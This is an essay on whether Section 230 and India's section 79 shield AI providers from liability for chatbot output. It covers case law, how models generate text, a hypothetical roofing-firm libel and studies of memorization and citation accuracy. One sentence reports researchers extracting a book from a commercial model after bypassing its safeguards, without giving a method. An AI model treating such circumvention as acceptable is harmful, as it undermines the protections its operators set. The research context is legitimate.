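# Section 230, Section 79 and Liability for What AI Systems Generate

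## What do Section 230 and Section 79 protect, and why were they enacted?

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act and section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protect online services from liability for third-party content, meaning information that comes from someone other than the service displaying it. Congress passed the American law in 1996. India's Parliament passed its Act in 2000 and rewrote section 79 in an amendment that took effect in 2009. Suppose a user posts a damaging lie about a neighbor on a message board. The neighbor can sue the user in either country, but whether the neighbor can also sue the company that runs the board depends on section 230 in the US and section 79 in India.

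Generative AI fits this arrangement badly. A chatbot answers a question in sentences that no user wrote and that may exist nowhere else. If the answer falsely accuses a real person of fraud, that person will want to hold the AI provider, the company that offers the model to users, responsible. The provider may reply that it runs an online service like any other and that the law protects it. Judges, officials and scholars disagree about whether it is right, and much of the disagreement is about the exact wording of two statutes whose drafters had bulletin boards and auction sites in mind.

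Those words are hard to apply to a language model because of how it writes. Software first splits the user's prompt into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. The model is a neural network with billions of numerical settings, which its developers fixed by training it on a vast body of text and then on examples of good answers. It calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", for example, "Paris" gets a high probability and "cheese" a tiny one. The system picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end. The model composes each answer this way rather than looking up a finished one, although it can reproduce passages that appeared often in its training text. The same prompt can yield different answers on different days. The procedure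 itself does not check sentences against the facts, so a model can produce a fluent falsehood that appears in none of its training documents. Many products add retrieval, which fetches documents at the time of the query and supplies them to the model, but the model still composes its answer token by token.

### Publishers, distributors and two early cases

In American defamation law, a business's liability for spreading a libel has long depended on how much control it had over the material. A newspaper, which lawyers call a publisher, is liable for repeating a false and damaging statement as if it had made the statement first. Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has required proof that the newspaper was at some fault, but it can still be liable for a line its editors never noticed. A bookshop or library, which lawyers call a distributor, is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, of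 the libel on its shelves. *The CompuServe Case* (1992), by Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, traces the distributor rule to *Smith v. California*, a Supreme Court decision about obscenity. If booksellers were liable for every page in the shop, they would have to read every book before selling it, and some would leave the trade.

The Southern District of New York was the first federal court that had to decide where an online service fell on this scale, in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991). CompuServe sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 forums. An independent company managed its Journalism Forum under contract. Through that company, the forum carried *Rumorville*, a separate firm's daily newsletter about broadcasting. Skuttlebut, a rival start-up, sued over items in the newsletter, including one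 that called it a "new start-up scam". CompuServe had no chance to read *Rumorville* before its publisher uploaded it, and maintained that nobody had complained about the newsletter before the suit.

For its motion, CompuServe conceded that the statements were defamatory and argued only that it was a distributor. Judge Peter Leisure agreed, calling the service an electronic, for-profit library with little or no editorial control over the publications it chose to carry. As a distributor, CompuServe could be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements. The plaintiffs had no evidence that it did, so CompuServe won without a trial.

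Prodigy, a competitor, lost the same defense four years later because it had marketed itself as the family-friendly network. In October 1994 an unidentified user of "Money Talk", its financial bulletin board, wrote that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud in a share offering and was a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired". Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for libel. In May 1995 Justice Stuart Ain of the New York trial court ruled that Prodigy was a publisher. Computer underground Digest (1995) printed his opinion in full.

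Ain relied on Prodigy's efforts to keep its boards clean. Prodigy issued content guidelines, ran software that screened every posting for offensive language, and engaged "Board Leaders" who enforced the guidelines and had an emergency delete function. It had also compared itself in print to a responsible newspaper. Prodigy objected that users posted 60,000 messages a day and that nobody could review them all by hand, but Ain thought partial control was still editorial control. He agreed with *Cubby* that courts should generally treat bulletin boards like bookstores and libraries, but said Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control" had put it in a different position. He answered the worry that networks would now stop moderating altogether by saying that the market might pay them for the extra risk.

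The ruling did not make Prodigy pay anything. It opened the way to a trial on whether the statements were false and whether Prodigy had taken sufficient care, as the MediaLawLetter (1995) reported. Stratton Oakmont agreed to drop its $200 million suit in late October, before any trial, according to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995), a notice from a press-freedom organization. But message board operators could see from the two decisions that a service that deleted obscenity and insults took on a newspaper's liability for every message it missed, while one that left everything up was a distributor, liable only for what it knew about.

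### Section 230, clause by clause

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed the provision that became Section 230 in the summer of 1995, and Cox discussed both cases on the House floor. It became law on February 8, 1996, as part of a statute aimed mostly at indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down the statute's central indecency provisions the next year but left Section 230 in force. The section's official heading in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, reflects Congress's disagreement with *Stratton Oakmont*. So does a stated policy of removing disincentives to develop and use filtering tools for parents. Congress also stated a broader aim of preserving a competitive market for online services "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

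Subsection (c)(1) is a single sentence. "No provider or user of an interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". A defendant who invokes it therefore has to establish three things:

- it provides or uses an interactive computer service;
- the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information;
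- somebody else provided that information.

The sentence has the same wording in a release of the U.S. Code's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs* from the 119th Congress (2025–2026).

Section 230's meaning depends mostly on the definitions in subsection (f). Paragraph (f)(2) defines an interactive computer service as any information service, system or "access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Under (f)(4), access software includes tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" and tools that search, organize, reorganize or translate it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers fits these definitions fairly well.

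The definition in (f)(3) is harder for an AI provider. An information content provider is any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. A company can be both a service and a content provider. A newspaper's website, for example, is a service as to its readers' comments and a content provider as to its own articles. Because (c)(1) covers only information from *another* content provider, a service has no protection for what it helped to create or develop. Courts decide whether a service helped too much by applying the material contribution test, under which it must have helped to make the content unlawful, beyond displaying it.

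The words "treated as the publisher or speaker" also limit the protection to claims based on a company's decision to carry someone else's words. A claim based on another duty, such as the duty to keep a promise the company made, can fall outside that protection even when user content is involved.

Subsection (c)(2) directly protects moderation. Under paragraph (A), a service is not liable for voluntarily restricting, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Paragraph (B) extends the protection to anyone who gives others the technical means to restrict such material, such as a maker of filtering software. A service can thus use (c)(1) against a claim by someone whom a post has injured and (c)(2) against a claim by a user whose post it deleted, though courts have often applied (c)(1)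 to the second kind of claim as well.

Subsection (e) lists the laws that Section 230 leaves alone:

- **Federal criminal law.** Prosecutors can charge a service under any federal criminal statute, including those on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children.
- **Intellectual property.** Section 230 neither limits nor expands it, so a copyright owner's claim goes ahead under copyright law and its own, separate rules for hosts.
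- **Communications privacy.** The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which restricts wiretapping, and similar state laws continue to apply.
- **Sex trafficking.** Congress added this exception in 2018. It allows certain federal civil claims by trafficking victims and certain state prosecutions for trafficking or for promoting prostitution. Good-faith removal under (c)(2)(A) stays protected even here.

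Section 230 treats state law differently. States may enforce laws consistent with it, but no one may bring a claim or impose liability under a state or local law that conflicts with it. Defamation, negligence and most other grounds for suing over speech come from state law, which is why a one-sentence federal provision defeats so many suits. It also blocks state criminal charges that would treat a service as the speaker of a user's words, unless the 2018 exception applies.

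### How *Zeran* ended liability after notice

In 1996, Congress barred anyone from treating a service as a publisher but did not mention distributors. This left open whether a service that knew about a libel and did not remove it could still be liable, as a bookseller who knowingly sold a libelous book would be.

Kenneth Zeran was a very sympathetic plaintiff to make that argument. In April 1995, six days after the bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with jokes about the attack. Buyers were to call "Ken" at Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisement, but he could not change his number because he ran his business from it. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, including death threats. He telephoned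 AOL on the first day and repeatedly afterward. An employee promised to take the first message down, but new ones appeared, and AOL refused as a matter of policy to post a retraction. Zeran sued AOL for negligence in removing the messages too slowly, refusing the retraction and failing to screen for repeats.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a unanimous Fourth Circuit panel ruled for AOL. It was the first federal appeals court to interpret Section 230, as RCFP's *Court finds America Online protected from suit over content* (1997) noted. Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that only someone who publishes a statement can be liable for defamation, so a distributor must be a kind of publisher held to a more lenient standard. When Congress barred courts from treating a service as a publisher, it therefore barred distributor liability too. In Wilkinson's view, notifying the service did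 not change this, because a service that receives a complaint must decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the posting, and those are a publisher's decisions. Zeran's complaint alleged negligence, but the court considered it an ordinary defamation claim.

Wilkinson also argued from the consequences of a notice and removal system, in which a service becomes liable only for content it leaves up after being told of it. Each complaint would require a fast investigation and a legal judgment, on a service with millions of postings. Because the service would risk liability only by leaving a message up, it would tend to remove whatever anyone complained about, lawful or not. This over-removal is still the standard objection to such systems. Active moderation would increase the company's legal risk, since its own staff would keep discovering material it could then be said to know about. And anyone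 who disliked a piece of speech would have what the Fourth Circuit called a "no-cost means" of setting up a lawsuit against the service.

The textual half of this reasoning has drawn steady criticism. FindLaw's commentary *Zeran v. AOL* complained that Wilkinson read into (c)(1) an immunity from "any cause of action" that would make a service liable for a user's information, going well beyond the narrower grounds on which the trial judge had also ruled for AOL. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that a Congress which had just seen *Cubby* and *Stratton Oakmont* decided on the difference between publishers and distributors would have named distributors if it had meant to include them. That is a fair point about drafting, but Wilkinson's account of defamation law is orthodox, and most courts have followed him. The California Supreme Court's *Barrett v. Rosenthal* rejected distributor liability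 in 2006 and applied the immunity to an individual who had reposted someone else's article, because (c)(1) protects any "provider or user". The Texas Supreme Court acknowledged the dispute in 2021 but kept the prevailing reading for ordinary negligence claims.

*Zeran* also mattered for procedure. The Fourth Circuit accepted every fact in the complaint as true and still ended the case on the pleadings, before either side had to hand over documents or question witnesses. For a company with millions of users, ending a case this early can matter nearly as much as winning it. Zeran had no one to sue for the original messages because he never found the person who posted them. He said AOL's poor records had made it impossible to identify the poster.

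### Section 79 and its conditions

India's Parliament first addressed the same problem in a law on electronic commerce. *The Information Technology Act, 2000* gave legal recognition to electronic transactions, following a model law that the United Nations General Assembly had adopted in 1997. Its original section 79 protected a "network service provider" only from liability under the Act itself, and only if the provider proved that it had not known of the offense or had exercised all due diligence to prevent it.

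The weakness of that protection became obvious in 2004, when a user listed an obscene video clip for sale on the auction site Bazee.com and the police arrested its chief executive, Avnish Bajaj. The Delhi High Court held that such a website could be liable under both the Penal Code and the Information Technology Act. According to CFO India, a trade magazine, the decision prompted an industry-wide appeal for an exemption for user content. Parliament responded with *The Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008* (2009), which received presidential assent in February 2009. Congress had acted after a libel ruling against a company that moderated content. Parliament was responding to an arrest over a user's listing, so it had less reason to concentrate on moderation, and the Act's text reflects this.

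The amended Act protects intermediaries. Parliament of India's *Section 2(1)(w) in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000) defines an intermediary as any person who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or "provides any service with respect to that record". Its examples include telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, payment sites, marketplaces and cyber cafes. The definition applies "with respect to any particular electronic records", so a company can be an intermediary for one record but not another. The Act distinguishes an intermediary from an originator, who sends, generates, stores or transmits an electronic message.

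Parliament of India's *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000) opens with a protection at least as wide as the American one. Despite any other law, an intermediary is not civilly or criminally liable for third-party information that it hosts or makes available. An explanation at the end defines third-party information as whatever an intermediary deals with "in his capacity as an intermediary". This definition is nearly circular, because one must decide whether the company was acting as an intermediary when it handled the content before deciding whether the content qualifies.

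Subsection (2) then sets the conditions. An intermediary can qualify under clause (a), if its function is limited to providing access to a system over which other people's information travels or on which it is temporarily stored or hosted. Otherwise it must satisfy clause (b), and refrain from all of the following:

- initiating the transmission;
- selecting its receiver;
- selecting or modifying the information it contains.

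Clause (c) applies whichever of these routes the company takes. It requires due diligence and compliance with any guidelines that the central government issues.

Clause (c) lets the government add conditions without returning to Parliament, and it has done so several times. Its 2021 Rules require intermediaries to publish terms of use and appoint a grievance officer, and they put heavier duties on social media services with more than five million registered users in India, according to a timeline from the research institute ICRIER. A later amendment requires intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting prohibited content, and gives users 30 days to appeal a grievance officer's decision to a government-appointed committee, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Amendments to IT Rules 2021*. Further rules in 2026 addressed artificially generated content. An intermediary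 that does not follow the Rules loses the protection of section 79.

An intermediary can also lose its protection under subsection (3). Clause (a) applies if the intermediary conspired in, abetted, aided or induced the unlawful act. Clause (b), India's version of notice and removal, applies if the intermediary has "actual knowledge" that someone is using material under its control to commit an unlawful act, or receives notice of this from the government, and then fails to remove the material expeditiously.

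Read literally, "actual knowledge" might include knowledge gained from any complaint, which would have exposed Indian services to the notice-based liability that the Fourth Circuit refused to impose on AOL. The Supreme Court of India rejected that reading in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), holding that actual knowledge means knowledge of a court order directing the intermediary to remove the material. Its reason resembled Wilkinson's: companies such as Google and Facebook receive millions of requests and could not be expected to judge which ones were legitimate. A private complaint therefore does not by itself end the protection, except in copyright cases, where the Delhi High Court held in *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016) that specific notice from the owner of a work can be enough.

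The court still allowed notices from the government. These had to stay within the grounds on which India's Constitution permits restrictions on speech, such as public order, decency and defamation, but they did not need a judge's approval. The lawyer Sai Deepak (2015) objected in *India intermediary liability regime a historic opportunity missed by the Supreme Court* that this left the executive to decide what was unlawful. His objection remains relevant. In *X Corp v. Union of India*, the company, formerly Twitter, asked the Karnataka High Court to declare that section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to order blocking and that such orders must go through section 69A, which has its own procedure. The court dismissed the petition in September 2025.

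### Immunity and safe harbor

An immunity bars a claim whether or not the defendant did wrong, while a safe harbor protects a defendant only as long as it meets stated conditions. Section 230 is nearly a pure immunity. Subsection (c)(2)(A) requires good faith, but (c)(1) does not require a service to take care, register or respond to complaints. Subsection (d) requires services to tell customers about parental-control tools, but the statute does not make the immunity depend on doing so. Section 79 is a safe harbor with many conditions, some of which the government can change by notification. The phrase "conditional immunity" appears in discussions of both laws, but it describes Section 79 much better.

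The difference is greatest for moderation. An American service can screen, rank and delete content without losing the protection of (c)(1), which was the point of passing that provision. An Indian service that does the same may lose protection because of the words "select or modify". It relies partly on a proviso in the 2021 Rules under which removals made in line with those Rules do not count against it. Six features of the two laws affect whether an AI provider could claim either protection.

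| Feature | Section 230 (United States) | Section 79 (India) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected party | Any provider or user of an interactive computer service | An intermediary, assessed for each electronic record |
| Source of the content | Another information content provider; no protection for content the service helped to create or develop | A third party, where the company handles the information as an intermediary |
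| Claims covered | Civil claims and state charges that treat the service as publisher or speaker; not federal crimes, intellectual property, communications privacy or specified sex-trafficking claims | Civil and criminal liability under any law, with special treatment of copyright |
| Effect of notice | None, under *Zeran* | Protection ends if the service does not promptly obey a court order or government notice |
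| Effect of moderation | No loss of immunity; (c)(2) separately protects good-faith removal | Selecting or modifying information can end protection; the 2021 Rules exempt removals that follow them |
| Procedural effect | A court can dismiss the claim on the pleadings | The service usually has to show that it met the conditions, which can require evidence |

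## Who is the author of a model's output?

An AI provider that invokes Section 230(c)(1) has to show that somebody else provided the words in dispute. A message board can usually do this easily, because a user wrote the post. A chatbot's answer has several possible authors, including the company. Even partial authorship by the company may defeat its claim to immunity, since anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information counts as its content provider.

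A literal reading of "in part" would leave almost nothing of the immunity, though, because every website adds something to what its users write, even if only a typeface and a text box. Courts have had to decide which additions count. The test they use grew out of two California disputes, one over a dating site and the other over a roommate-finding site.

### From *Carafano* to *Roommates.com*

The Ninth Circuit case *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com, Inc.* (2003) concerned a fake profile of the actress Christianne Carafano, which someone using a computer in Berlin posted on the dating site Matchmaker.com in October 1999. The profile included her photographs and home address and said she was looking for a one-night stand. Strangers left her sexual messages, somebody faxed a threat that mentioned her son, and she and her son stayed away from home for months. Matchmaker had written the profile's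 questionnaire but not the answers. The questionnaire had more than fifty multiple-choice questions, each with between four and nineteen possible answers. The trial judge thought that writing it made the company a provider of part of the content.

The appeals court, which covers California and eight other western states, disagreed. It held that a service keeps its full immunity as long as a third party willingly provides "the essential published content". Matchmaker's questions had shaped the profile, but the company was not responsible for the "underlying misinformation". The court added, more broadly, that "no profile has any content until a user actively creates it". The same reasoning, applied to chats instead of profiles, is much of the case for protecting an AI provider.

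Five years later, in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), an eleven-judge panel of the same court, the Ninth Circuit, disowned that remark. Roommates.com required every subscriber to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and to choose from drop-down menus whom they would live with. Two fair-housing groups sued, arguing that the site was a housing broker doing online what brokers may not do offline.

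Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the majority, assessed each of the site's functions separately. The company had no immunity for the questions, because it had written them. It also had none for the resulting profiles, or for the search system that used them to hide listings, because it had forced subscribers to answer and had supplied the permitted answers. But it kept its immunity for an open-ended essay box headed "Additional Comments", where some subscribers asked for white roommates only. The company published those essays as written and had done nothing to encourage the discriminatory ones.

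Kozinski read "development" of content to mean "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness", rather than merely augmenting it. An editor who corrects a user's spelling or trims a message for length keeps the immunity. An editor loses it by deleting the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting, because the deletion makes an innocent message libelous. A search engine that answers a query for a "white roommate" keeps the immunity because it is a neutral tool that works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. To spare websites "death by ten thousand duck-bites", Kozinski said, courts should decide close cases in their favor.

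Three judges dissented in part. Judge Margaret McKeown thought the majority had confused immunity with liability and had put at risk every site that sorts its users' information with menus. Roommates.com eventually won in 2012, when the same court decided that the housing laws do not apply to a person's choice of roommate.

The litigator Ryan (2024) recounts in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* that later courts mostly used the test to protect services. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that Facebook's algorithms had not developed Hamas's posts by recommending them, because the posts reached readers "materially unaltered". The D.C. Circuit held that Google was protected when it turned locksmiths' address data into pinpoints on a map. The Sixth Circuit held that merely encouraging a post does not count as developing it.

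Courts have also denied services immunity. Accusearch sold confidential telephone records that it had paid researchers to obtain. The Tenth Circuit held in 2009 that Accusearch had developed the records, even though it had not altered them. In *Vargas v. Facebook* (2023), the Ninth Circuit denied immunity for an advertising tool that let housing advertisers exclude protected groups. Facebook had written the categories, and offering the same tool to other advertisers did not make it neutral.

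A chatbot resembles the "Additional Comments" box in that it gives users a blank space that does not invite them to look for libels. But the comparison covers only what the user types. Roommates.com published its subscribers' essays without writing replies, whereas a chatbot exists to reply. The services that won the neutral-tools cases had also passed on somebody else's content largely intact.

The *Roommates.com* opinion also responds to two arguments that an AI provider might make. If the provider argued that everything in the output came originally from other people's text, Kozinski's answer would be that granting immunity whenever a website uses data first obtained from third parties would "eviscerate" the exception for co-developers. To the argument that nothing happens until the user presses a key, he replied that a projectionist may press the last button before a film appears, but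 that doesn't make the projectionist its sole producer.

Kozinski also stressed that the statute lists creation and development separately. He defined development as material contribution, a test for cases where a service has worked on somebody else's existing information. If a company created the information outright, a court does not need the test. A court therefore has to identify the existing information a model worked on before measuring how much the model added.

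### Where a sentence comes from

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) describes an AI system as a possible conduit for speech from the training data, the developer's choices in training, and random variation. A chatbot with retrieval also draws on the pages it fetches and on the user's prompt. Any one sentence therefore has five sources, and the case for treating each as "another information content provider" varies greatly.

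Training text determines most of what a model can write about the world, but the model mainly retains statistical associations from it and few whole sentences. Henderson and colleagues report that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely said one of them, Lemley, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had written academic articles about trade secrets, and they suspect that the model connected his name with trade secrets and trade secrets with misappropriation. Many people wrote the texts behind that association, and none of them had accused him of anything.

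The people who wrote the training data did not send their work to an AI company for publication. Kozinski's opinion discusses a similar problem in an earlier case about an emailed newsletter. He wrote that if an editor publishes a message without believing that its author offered it for posting, the editor has made the decision to publish and counts as a developer. Applied to training data, this reasoning would be a serious objection to immunity. It may be too broad, however, because search engines also copy pages that nobody submitted to them, and courts protect search engines.

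Retrieved pages are the best candidates for a source other than the AI provider. Each has an address and usually an identifiable author, and the system fetched it to answer the user's specific question. If the page contains an accusation that the output repeats, someone other than the provider made it first.

The company contributes more to the output than it may appear to. After the first round of training, developers typically hire contractors to write example answers and rate the system's attempts, then adjust the model to imitate what the contractors preferred. Henderson and colleagues think this arguably makes the developer more like a company writing for its own site, while ratings that users volunteer might still count as third-party content. The company or a deployer also writes hidden instructions that the system adds to each conversation, which can set the tone, the persona and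 the subjects to avoid. The training and instructions would not usually mention a roofing firm, but they affect whether the model answers a question about one with a confident story or a statement that it has no information.

Prompts vary more than any other source. Some contain a complete accusation and a request to fix its grammar, while others contain only a name and a question mark. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) cites the European scholar Philipp Hacker and his colleagues, who argue that people who request information from a model "can hardly be said to provide" it. That is surely right when the user only asks a question, but it is wrong when the prompt supplies the facts.

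A model picks its tokens partly at random, so one user may get a clean answer about a firm and the next user an accusation. A random draw cannot be "another information content provider", because the definition covers only a "person or entity". The randomness also does little to distance the company from the result. Binns and Edwards recall a 2009 English ruling that Google did not publish its search snippets, because software assembled them with no human review. An Australian court rejected that reasoning on the ground that search engines operate precisely as their owners intend. The same ground applies to chatbots, since their owners chose to have them sample.

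### One accusation, five ways

Larkfield Roofing is an imaginary, honest firm. In each of the following scenarios, a chatbot produces a sentence that accuses the firm of fraud or links it to a fraud, and the firm sues the AI provider for libel.

| Version | What the model had to work from | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | A customer's false post on a review site: "Larkfield Roofing took my $8,000 deposit and never came back. Frauds." | One customer wrote: "Larkfield Roofing took my $8,000 deposit and never came back. Frauds." |
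| Faithful summary | The same post | A reviewer accuses Larkfield Roofing of fraud, saying it kept an $8,000 deposit and did no work. |
| Merger | A directory entry for Larkfield Roofing, and a true news report that the owner of Larkfield Exteriors, an unrelated firm, pleaded guilty to insurance fraud | Larkfield Roofing is a local contractor whose owner pleaded guilty to insurance fraud. |
| Invention | No page at all; the user asked whether the firm had ever been in legal trouble | In 2021 the state attorney general sued Larkfield Roofing for defrauding elderly homeowners. |
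| Polished falsehood | A rival's prompt: "make this sound better: larkfield roofing robbed me of 8 grand, total frauds" | Larkfield Roofing took $8,000 from me under false pretenses. I urge other homeowners to avoid this fraudulent company. |

The provider would probably have immunity for the quotation. Even a lawyer arguing against immunity has conceded something very similar. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a woman killed in an ISIS attack sued over YouTube's recommendations. At the U.S. Supreme Court argument in February 2023, the family's lawyer, Eric Schnapper, said that a search engine displaying a snippet that calls John Doe a shoplifter would not be liable "because they didn't write that", according to the Court's transcript. He argued that thumbnails were different because YouTube supplied part of each one, but several justices seemed unconvinced.

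A system that can answer only in quotations can still mislead. Henderson and colleagues describe one that was asked what to do during a seizure and returned the part of a medical page that listed what *not* to do. The medical site supplied every word, but the advice was dangerous because of the extract the system chose. Henderson and colleagues doubt that a court would grant immunity in that case, and Kozinski's example of the deleted "not" supports their view.

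The faithful summary is the hardest of the five cases because the two ways of reading the statute lead to different results. The provider's system wrote the sentence, so on a literal reading the company is responsible at least in part for creating it. Under the material contribution test, a court would ask who contributed the false charge of fraud, and that was the reviewer. The model changed only the wording and the length, which Kozinski would let an editor do. I expect most courts to follow the test, though in the search snippet cases the engine had mostly copied the text, and a full paraphrase goes further. If the review had ended by saying that the firm returned the money the next day, and the summary left that out, the omission could itself be the material contribution.

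In the merger, both source pages are accurate and lawful. The libel exists only because the system joined them, so the provider supplied very few of the facts but everything that makes the output unlawful. That seems a clear reason to deny immunity, but *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) is a precedent against doing so. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name and found a Google snippet in which the words "indecency with a child" were followed, after an ellipsis, by the title of a lawsuit of his. The two phrases came from neighboring entries in a list of Texas cases, and he had nothing to do with the first. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune.

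The case is distinguishable because Google displayed words from one page in their original order, and a reader who followed the link would have seen two separate entries. The sentence about Larkfield Roofing, by contrast, contains a claim that appears on no page. Henderson and colleagues make much the same distinction for retrieval systems, which they think courts will treat like snippets until the system adds something that appears in none of its sources.

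No author in the training data made the invented accusation against the firm, and the user only asked a question. The provider could truthfully say that its software applied the same neutral procedure to this question as to every other. But the neutral-tools cases excuse a company for what another person does with its tool, and here no other person made the accusation.

Among outputs that the model words itself, the polished falsehood gives the AI provider its strongest defence. The rival thought up the lie, typed it and asked for help with the style, much as Carafano's impersonator used Matchmaker's form. Better prose may make the lie more believable, but the rival had already made the full accusation of fraud. The provider would be answerable for any fact the model added, such as a claim that "court records confirm" the theft. And if the rival had typed only "write a damaging review of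 Larkfield Roofing", leaving the model to make up the allegations, the output would be much closer to a falsehood the model invented itself. The law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts may end up treating model and user as co-creators, though he says there is no clear precedent for that status (Reason, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, 2026).

### How often models copy, and how often they stray

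In 2023, Henderson and colleagues placed models on a spectrum between a search engine and a "creative engine". They thought models mostly worked at the creative end and copied only small snippets verbatim. Researchers have since found much more copying, at least when they looked for it.

*Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper, Gokaslan, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers cut books into passages of 100 tokens, gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a better than even chance of doing so for 42 percent of the first *Harry Potter* book. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books.

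Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then tested commercial chatbots in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*. They gave each chatbot the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent of the same *Harry Potter* book nearly word for word and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 percent, both without any trick to get around a refusal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4 percent.

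Ordinary requests produce less copied text. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) asked chatbots for things like letters and tutorials, then searched the web for passages of at least 50 characters that matched the output. Up to 15 percent of the output matched, well above the figure for comparable human writing. Fifty characters is eight or nine words, so some of the matches will be stock phrases.

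These results help AI providers a little. A model that recites a page of somebody's book is passing on information that another person created, however the text was processed in between. But the extraction studies used prompts designed to bring out memorized text, and very famous books that occur many times in training data, while a roofing firm may appear on three web pages. Henderson and colleagues point out that a model tends to give a best guess about rarely mentioned names, so memorized text is least likely to explain answers about the people and businesses that models most easily get wrong. The percentages also do not settle any particular case, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Carafano* that what matters is who created "the particular information at issue". Even if 15 percent of an answer is copied, the accusation may well be in the rest.

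Arguing that output is copied can also hurt the companies. Section 230 does not protect them from copyright claims, and in those cases an AI provider wants its output to count as new. Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *Unsettled Law*, describe the argument that outputs are "transformative" compared with the training data. A company can make that argument in one case and claim in another that its output is all third-party content, since the cases may concern different outputs, but the two positions are in tension.

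*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) measured how well generated answers match the sources they cite, which is relevant to the summary and the merger. People checked answers from four AI search products sentence by sentence. The citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences, and 74.5 percent of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

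For *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants*, the BBC (2025) let four assistants use its website and asked them 100 questions about the news. Its journalists found that 13 percent of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. That rate is surprisingly high for the version of the Larkfield example in which the provider should feel safest. In a larger study that October, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, serious sourcing problems in 31 percent and major inaccuracies in 20 percent.

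The companies have since replaced all of these models, and error rates may have fallen. An unsupported sentence is not necessarily false, let alone defamatory. Still, the studies establish that a citation beneath a sentence is weak evidence that the cited author provided that sentence. To classify an answer about Larkfield Roofing, a court would need to compare it with the page and see the provider's record of which pages the system had fetched.

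### The argument over the text

The most developed argument for coverage appeared within months of ChatGPT's release, in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), by Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress. Miers began with the search cases, in which courts had protected Google's snippets (*O'Kroley*) and autocomplete, the feature that suggests how to finish a query. The federal trial court in the autocomplete case, *Obado v. Magedson* (2014), reasoned that a suggestion shows only that other people have connected a name with certain words. Miers argued that ChatGPT was similar, and worked like the "Additional Comments" box, because it drew all its material from third parties and did nothing until a user prompted it, and because OpenAI discouraged unlawful requests. Miers allowed an exception for a company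 that deliberately hard-coded unlawful answers. Techdirt's later post *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* called Miers's argument convincing.

The comparison with autocomplete is weaker than it sounds. Under *Obado*'s reasoning, a suggested search shows that other users have linked a name and a word. But a chatbot that writes that the attorney general sued Larkfield Roofing makes a claim about the firm that no other person has made. The model learned all its words and associations from other people's writing, but so does every human author. Miers seems to have recognized some of this at the time, writing in reply to a reader below the article that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and that a better one was that the user who writes the prompt creates the content. That argument works well when the user supplies a falsehood for the model to polish, but badly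 when the user only asks a question.

A related argument relies on the algorithm's neutrality. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer interviewed in *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (Nolan, 2025), noted that some courts excuse a company for what a "content neutral" algorithm returns in response to a user's input. Walke did not think this should protect AI providers, because the platform's own code generates the content. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Nolan that immunity often survives when a system pulls out quotes and snippets, but that a chatbot's personalized answers look much more like "authored speech".

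Miers was replying to *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (Perault, 2023), in which the technology policy scholar Matt Perault made the opposing case. According to Techdirt, he argued that ChatGPT is an information content provider because it co-creates its output and contributes materially to it. He did not welcome this result, and warned that companies would narrow what they offered.

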